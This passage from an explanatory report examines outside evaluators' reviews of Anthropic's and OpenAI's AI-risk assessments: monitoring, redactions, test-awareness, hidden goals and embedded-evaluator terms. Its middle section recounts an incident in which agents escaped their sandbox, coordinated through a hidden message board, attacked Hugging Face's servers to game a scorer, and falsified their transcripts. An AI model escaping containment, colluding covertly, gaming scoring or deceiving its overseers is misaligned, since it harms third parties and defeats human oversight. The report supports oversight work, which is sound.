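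Anthropic and METR still had one significant disagreement, about hidden goals. Anthropic argued that a model planning something complex would have to reason in writing, where monitors could see it. METR replied that a model might learn in training to conceal its goals habitually, without reasoning about it. It might learn to recognise tests in the same way, and would then pass Anthropic's alignment tests even if it had hidden goals. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because of its limited capabilities.

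METR also thought Anthropic might be giving too much weight to its auditing games, including the one in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. METR was not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, could catch behaviour that was so broad, strange and easy to trigger. It considered this weak evidence about whether Anthropic would catch a rarer or subtler fault.

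### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which is unusual, because a reader normally has no way to judge what a company has removed. METR compared the two versions of the report and asked four questions:

1. What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Did its public reasons for removing it hold up?
3. Did the redactions balance the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in knowing?
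4. Did any of the removed information matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be fairly sure nothing was missing elsewhere. METR accepted Anthropic's two reasons for the redactions, which were preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets.

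METR objected to one omission. Anthropic had removed the information it used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, and the final report says that METR had received an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, a measure that counts improvements in training methods as well as extra hardware. METR found the estimate reassuring and agreed that the figure itself should stay secret, but could not directly verify it, so readers still have to rely on Anthropic for its accuracy.

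METR also tried to indicate wherever its own conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence. For example, it wrote that it had relied partly on redacted information in concluding that the findings on Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1. Readers can see from such a note that they can't check the conclusion themselves, but they can't judge how strong the hidden evidence is.

The later reviews had different terms. Anthropic could redact any part of the October 2026 review or veto the whole review, but did neither. For the November review, it could redact any nonpublic information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

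Anthropic used the power extensively on a companion report about how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR, as quoted by thezvi, the full version ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public could see METR's conclusions but only the weaker evidence for them. Someone who thinks METR overestimated the speed-up can't tell whether the removed evidence would answer the objection.

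### Two reviews in which the evidence fell short

In 2025, readers could see how many problems METR had raised in its earlier draft, but not the draft itself. METR handled this better in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had changed its report during the exchange, so METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions. METR recommended the first review to readers because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

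METR (2026) had also seen an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused largely by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly doubted whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. By then the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without that record.

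Evidence from after the release was even more important in the next review. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

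Much of the argument relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options. It had also found in its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

A single survey answer can matter. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic asked 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace them, and all said no. With 95% confidence, up to 14% of all its researchers might still say yes. If one of the 20 had actually left the answer blank but would have said yes, the upper limit would rise to about 22%. Even then, the survey would measure only what researchers believe about the model, and they could be wrong.

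METR eventually accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do the research required, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated an important field. METR's agreement in May is therefore evidence that the risk was low, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds for saying so in February.

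Anthropic was revising this report too, and METR again published two reviews. The updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. These would improve the wording and correct a count, but they would not increase the size of the survey.

### October 2026: a low risk for a different reason

By August 2026, Anthropic had to assess the risks of much more capable models, including Claude Mythos 5. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, six of which concern what the models can do, whether they are misaligned, and whether Anthropic would limit the harm if they were.

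| Question | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| What can the models do? | They are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" |
| Are they misaligned? | Severe misalignment that is present everywhere but still unnoticed is very unlikely; the expected harm from known faults, and from severe ones that appear only in some situations, is low |
| Would safeguards limit the harm? | Likely for known faults and those that appear only in some situations; "somewhat likely" for unnoticed misalignment that is present everywhere |

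The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

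It matters why the risk is low, because Anthropic keeps making its models more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned. If it is, there is a 1% chance that it can cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The overall risk is then 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%. A company that had shown its training to be reliable could keep some of that confidence for the next model, but evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe doesn't apply to a stronger one.

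This is more worrying because, according to the report, Anthropic was least confident in its safeguards against any severe misalignment it had failed to notice. It relied on such misalignment being very unlikely, but METR thought Anthropic had not shown that it was.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would have missed it, the report's reassuring conclusion is weak evidence, like a report of no flaws from evaluators who miss most flaws.

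The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After seeing them, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In 2025, the withheld information had supported Anthropic's case, but this time it counted against the company. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since publishing them might help someone evade the monitoring. But even a careful reviewer with only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. METR could correct that impression by explaining how the examples had changed its view without describing them.

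METR had much less to work with than a year earlier. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the internal report alone and called their review "relatively lightweight", yet they were more critical of Anthropic's case than METR had been in 2025. Their review shows that reviewers can find important weaknesses by closely reading an unredacted argument, without interviews or a checklist. The difference between the two years doesn't show that long contact with staff makes reviewers lenient, because the models were also more capable, the report was different and METR had another year of experience.

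After Anthropic commented on a draft, the reviewers made minor changes to wording and method but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear. But a veto over publication can make reviewers more cautious even if the company never uses it, and readers may never hear of a blocked review.

### November 2026: METR makes its own estimate

For the November review, METR checked Anthropic's argument and also tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research. In May, it had complained that Anthropic considered only the full automation of research and overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before then. According to METR's account, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic supplied internal benchmark scores, figures on computing power and staffing, surveys of its teams, and records of how much code they had written. METR also interviewed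 about 15 key staff.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger is serious. Reviewers should therefore report separately on the level of risk and on whether a company has reached its own limits.

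METR's estimate was not fully independent. Anthropic had collected the data, and it withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR also did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. They probably understood the subject best, but if both were wrong about something, METR had few other ways to find out.

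METR also said that its view of what might slow down Anthropic's progress had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This supports giving reviewers deep access, since a reviewer who had stopped earlier would have reached a different conclusion. It is also a reason to be cautious about METR's final view, because more information might have changed it again.

### Confirming an assessment or testing it another way

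The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes confirming a developer's own assessment from testing it by different methods. A reviewer who confirms an assessment checks whether the developer did what it said and whether its evidence supports its conclusion. A reviewer who uses different methods tests the conclusion itself, without relying on the developer's approach.

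In the May review, Anthropic's argument did not support its conclusion, but METR's own tests and the public record suggested that the conclusion was right. METR would probably have rejected a correct conclusion if it had only checked the argument, while tests alone would have led it to agree with Anthropic without noticing how weak the survey was. A developer that relies on similar surveys for its next model needs to know about that weakness, even if the last conclusion happened to be correct.

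In 2025, METR considered making a more independent check by running Anthropic's monitors on METR's own examples of AI misbehaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, METR decided that the test would probably not be informative, because the behaviour in its examples was too different from what the monitors were meant to detect. That may well have been right, since a monitor could fail such a test and still be good at detecting what it was meant to detect. But in deciding whether to run the test, METR took advice from the company that the test would have assessed.

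A reviewer also needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer, so a reviewer could reproduce a score exactly and still know little about the risk. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

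Anthropic's reports partly meet this objection because they divide the case into claims that a reviewer can dispute one at a time. But claims that something is "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely" are hard to prove wrong. In 2025, METR asked for more precise claims, such as how long a task would have to be before Opus 4 could no longer hide what it was doing. It also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which result would change the conclusion.

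### Does starting from the developer's argument bias the reviewer?

A reviewer who begins with a developer's argument may accept the developer's framing of the problem. In 2025, Anthropic listed nine routes to sabotage, and METR assessed them one by one. METR agreed that each contributed little risk and that low risk from all nine implied low risk overall. A team that had started from scratch might have made a different list. A long, well-organised report by knowledgeable people is a strong suggestion, and the fingerprint experiments showed that strong suggestions can sway even experts.

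METR sometimes looked beyond Anthropic's argument. In 2025 it pointed out that Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could spoil individual safety experiments and paid too little attention to whether it could steer researchers towards the wrong projects. Its complaint in May about faster research was another example. But these are only the omissions METR noticed. Nobody has compared a team given both the evidence and the developer's argument with a team given the same evidence alone, so the size of the bias is unknown.

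However, the developer's argument and documents can reveal problems that an outsider would not know to look for. One of Anthropic's internal documents in 2025 mentioned a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model. METR could then ask what Anthropic had done about it and whether that had worked, which it would have had no reason to do if it had tested only the finished model. In 2026, the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring also came from Anthropic's own report.

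The most important correction in 2025 depended on both approaches. METR's question about the chain of thought came from a checklist it had adapted from the one it used for GPT-5, not from Anthropic's argument, but only Anthropic had the records needed to answer it. Reviewers can therefore reduce the bias by bringing their own questions. Before opening the report, they could list the ways they think a model might cause a catastrophe and the evidence that would convince them it won't. They could then start with anything on their list that the report doesn't mention.

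None of this would be enough against a developer trying to mislead the reviewers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a related pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The reviews of Anthropic's reports have similar weaknesses, because a dishonest company could answer a checklist falsely, leave an awkward document out of the material it shares, or submit a deliberately weak argument so that reviewers would praise it for making improvements.

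A company could also stop asking for reviews. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as promising only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could request an outside review of the August 2026 report, but it had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

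Reviewers would be harder to mislead if they could choose the documents and interviewees themselves. Suppose a company has 500 relevant internal documents, 25 of which contradict its report. If the company selects the 40 that reviewers see, it can leave out all 25. If the reviewers pick 40 at random, they have about an 88% chance of getting at least one of the 25. But they would need a complete list to pick from, and a company is unlikely to give them one unless they can look around inside the company. A METR team has been able to do that at Anthropic since October 2026.

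## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before the METR team started working inside Anthropic, three outsiders spent several days inside OpenAI to investigate an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents try to break into software. The agents escaped the isolated environment OpenAI had built for the test, and hundreds of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine how the agents had behaved. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

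### Six days with the records of the Hugging Face attack

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had discovered how to leave messages in a software repository they all used. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The evaluators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

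METR published its ideas for investigating such incidents on July 28, a day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, it suggested removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

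The agreement with OpenAI was much narrower. It covered seven questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions, and only the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and what OpenAI planned to do next. The evaluators could therefore describe what the agents did in those weeks but not investigate why the models were inclined to do it, which matters more for predicting the next incident.

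OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the evaluators back twice after they pointed out gaps in what they had seen.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Entries from the message board | State of the investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | 1.2 million | Better understanding, but most of the relevant activity missing |
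| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in all | 1.2 million | Nearly complete record of the agreed period |

During the second visit, the evaluators measured how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the evaluators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied the transcripts of all the agents that a simple search had linked to the board. The evaluators then traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author.

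A set with 30% of the activity can easily miss something rare. If only three agents had done something important, and each had a 30% chance of being in the set, the evaluators would have missed all three about a third of the time. The early set was also not a random sample. OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the break-in, so it could have left out agents that did other things.

The evaluators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. The evaluators found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler cases. If the investigation had ended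 after two days, they would have relied on the transcripts without knowing that agents could alter them.

### Reading the transcripts with the model under investigation

The evaluators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that the evaluators could not question. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers too. The evaluators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

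The evaluators had the full set of transcripts, but three people could not read it all. A transcript of one million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, the 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years, and many were several times that long. So the evaluators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI.

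Sol was also the model behind the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. The evaluators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an attacker had written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The evaluators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have noticed any. Future investigators could reduce this risk by having a model from a different family read some of the same transcripts. If the developer won't let the transcripts leave its premises, it could run an open-weight model there.

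### What OpenAI removed and what the evaluators softened

The evaluators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The evaluators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of method, and context about how it had trained and used the research model. The evaluators marked these gaps where they and OpenAI could agree on how to describe them, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

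Paraphrasing loses information here because the agents wrote in fragments whose meaning was often unclear. When the evaluators were unsure what a phrase meant, they put their guess in special brackets. A reader who sees only the guess can't interpret the original phrase for themselves.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the evaluators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they said they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had affected their "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. The three evaluators were acknowledging in their own work a pressure that Adan and colleagues had described in general terms. A wish to stay on good terms would be unlikely to change a count of messages, but it could easily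 change which findings come first and how alarming they sound. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the report's figures than its tone.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents in the United States. Investigators whose powers come from the law don't need to worry about being invited back. But no such body existed for AI, and OpenAI did hand over far more than it had first planned. The evaluators called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, acknowledged that their work had informed its analysis, but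 the evaluators had not seen the report beforehand or checked its claims.

### Three dismissals and the risks of informal contact

Greenblatt's contacts with OpenAI's staff became part of a dispute in which three safety researchers lost their jobs. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security team called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in September 2026 and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' architecture to an outside safety researcher, with whom some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Korbak had been on the team that OpenAI chose to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

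OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The company had not approved the use of Signal, but a spokeswoman said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers dispute this. They say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says he was told he had breached trust by using "unsanctioned channels". He says disappearing messages are a normal security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang says the reason she was given was her repeated access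 to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information to The Information, a news site that had published a story on September 1 about the design of GPT-6 Astra. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site. METR has since hired him.

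Neither side has published anything that settles the matter. Their accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can have permission to speak to an outsider and still break a rule about which channel to use. Disappearing messages make such a dispute harder to resolve, since the company can't see what the employee sent and the employee can't prove it was harmless.

Evaluators can also learn through informal contact about disagreements inside a company that official contacts may never mention. At OpenAI, staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Korbak says he warned that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. But evaluators can't cite a private message as evidence, and the employee who sends it takes most of the risk.

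Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors. If he is right, the dismissals may make staff more guarded with evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. A company could reduce the uncertainty by listing in writing what staff may not discuss, allowing everything else, and providing an approved channel that keeps a record. It would also have to promise not to read the records without a stated reason, or staff would use the channel only for things they would tell a manager.

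### Negotiations over who controls publication

While OpenAI was investigating the leak, both companies were negotiating with evaluators about longer stays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on October 5. Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by October 8.

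Both companies objected to this description. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that it redacted confidential information but let evaluators disclose major redactions. These positions still leave the companies a lot of control, because an evaluator who is free to write any conclusion may be unable to publish the evidence needed to persuade readers.

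The companies feared evaluators working inside one company might carry its secrets to another. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators inside one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might well prevent a leak, but staff would be less likely to speak freely to evaluators while a colleague watched. A ban on working at two companies at once would also have serious drawbacks if it covered whole organisations, because few have the necessary expertise and evaluators who have seen several companies can tell when one does something unusual.

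The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes security tests and audits at least once a year, with automated follow-up of alerts. Evaluators who want access to a company's most valuable secrets will have to accept some inspection of their own security.

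Evaluators also made demands. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September calling for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Prompt publication matters because a finding about a model can be out of date within months. The Hugging Face report came out ten days after the last visit, following two rounds of redaction by OpenAI.

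### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The company is developing three levels of access, with different rights to publish.

| Tier | Access | Who decides what evaluators publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
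| 2 | More information | Evaluators, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 |

METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

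Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This makes sharing the default outside the closed categories, so employees don't need a manager's approval to answer an evaluator's question.

SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Starting new evaluators with less of both makes some sense, since neither side knows how well the other protects secrets or handles disagreement. But an evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to make its first report agreeable. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance and basing them only on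 security and competence.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first announced embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators has argued against embedding anyone who has significant other business with the company. Even if Faculty's researchers are honest, a harsh report could damage a partnership worth more to Accenture than the evaluation. METR is unpaid, but it also depends on developers, as the value of the free credits it used in six days at OpenAI shows.

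### Measuring the pace of research from inside

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what deep access can add. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published it on November 5. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic therefore kept its broader right to redact.

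METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks, uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the data included models Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. Outsiders could not have measured these unreleased models. Anthropic had given a lower figure of 1.7 in the document published with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributed the difference to the newer models.

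Inside access also made METR confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI added about 0.8 times the earlier pace, and without it Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. At the ends of METR's range, the same share would mean AI added as little as 0.24 or as much as 1.6 times the earlier pace.

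Some of the evidence available to evaluators working inside was weak. In informal polls, employees with the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company. For example, if half of the work of improving a model becomes 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, stays the same, the whole job becomes only about 1.85 times as fast.

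METR also acknowledged that the benchmark index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow during METR's comparison period. Its team disagreed on some points. The evaluators do not seem to have simply confirmed their expectations, since thezvi reports that they had not foreseen a substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

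Anthropic redacted so much that METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to METR's statement as translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was studying.

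That argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any good evidence about the causes of rapid progress. A second team, perhaps from a government institute, could read the removed evidence and make its own estimate before seeing METR's. The public still couldn't check the evidence, but it would learn whether two groups of experts had drawn the same conclusion from it. This would be particularly useful here because METR said much of the removed evidence allowed several plausible interpretations.

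Anthropic's new terms did not apply to the November redactions, so the redactions don't show that the terms have failed. They do suggest a good test of the terms, which is whether Anthropic would redact a similar finding from METR's embedded team. Figures on research speed are not customer data, legal advice or, in most cases, descriptions of architecture, so readers would be able to see whether Anthropic keeps to its narrow categories or interprets them more broadly.

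### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On October 22, OpenAI disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research had worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. On November 16, it signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gives each evaluator the resources its assessment requires, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

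Apollo's terms are the best documented. It has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo receives training data and records of changes made during training, which OpenAI had kept out of the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator with a defined question and the right records may learn more than one with full access and no plan. But evaluators who see only selected material are less likely to come across a problem that nobody anticipated.

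OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

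Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. The rule protects OpenAI if the engineer is mistaken, and it gives Apollo a reason to look for a log that would confirm the claim. But if there is no log, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and OpenAI may guess who made the claim. After the dismissals, an employee might prefer not to mention the monitor. Apollo could protect its sources somewhat by asking OpenAI to confirm a long list of facts, most of which Apollo had learned elsewhere.

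### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits in one important respect, because someone who is there every day can notice a change between official reviews, ask about it while people still remember the reasons, and compare what staff do with what the policy requires.

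A bank has a legal duty to admit its examiners and can't replace them with friendlier ones, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and made their promises voluntarily. The agreement that AI companies signed at the White House in September did not specify how outside reviews should work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Contracts could make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill by requiring a long notice period and guaranteeing the right to publish a final report if the company ends the arrangement. A company could still decline to renew, but the evaluator could disclose that in its report.

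Unlike most bank examiners, METR can publish its findings. Regulators usually keep their findings about individual banks confidential, but they can privately order a bank to fix a problem. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so publication is its main source of influence, and every redaction reduces that influence more than it would reduce a regulator's.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. If a company produced 500 relevant documents a week, for example, and each of the six read ten, they would see 12% of them.

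The team can still be useful, because six people who choose what to read can follow a suspicion to its source, which they couldn't do with a random 12% of the documents. But their finding no problem in an area means little unless they also disclose how much of it they examined. METR's check of 100 random messages at OpenAI gave readers such a figure, and an embedded team could do something similar with incident reports or training records.

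It would be hard to make the teams much bigger soon. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. AI companies compete for the same people. Rotating staff, which helps stop bank examiners from growing too close to a bank, is difficult for an evaluator with so few people.

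Some trade secrets are also evidence of risk, and more staff would not solve that problem. Anthropic keeps model architecture closed because it considers a leak especially likely and harmful. But a model's architecture affects how much of its reasoning it writes down, and so how much a monitor can see. The three dismissed researchers had warned about architectures that leave less of the reasoning written down. In 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement partly because there were no risky changes to its architecture. A team allowed to see everything except the architecture could therefore miss a change that makes its other evidence less reliable.

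Evaluators can narrow this gap without seeing the design. They can measure how hard a problem a new model can solve when it isn't allowed to write out any reasoning, and compare the result with the previous model's. They can also ask the developer to say in writing, without explaining how, whether the new design lets the model do more of its thinking unseen. If the score jumps and the developer says no, the evaluators have good reason to ask for an exception to the rule. The score could also rise because the model is more capable, so neither check is enough alone.

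## What codes, standards and laws require developers to provide

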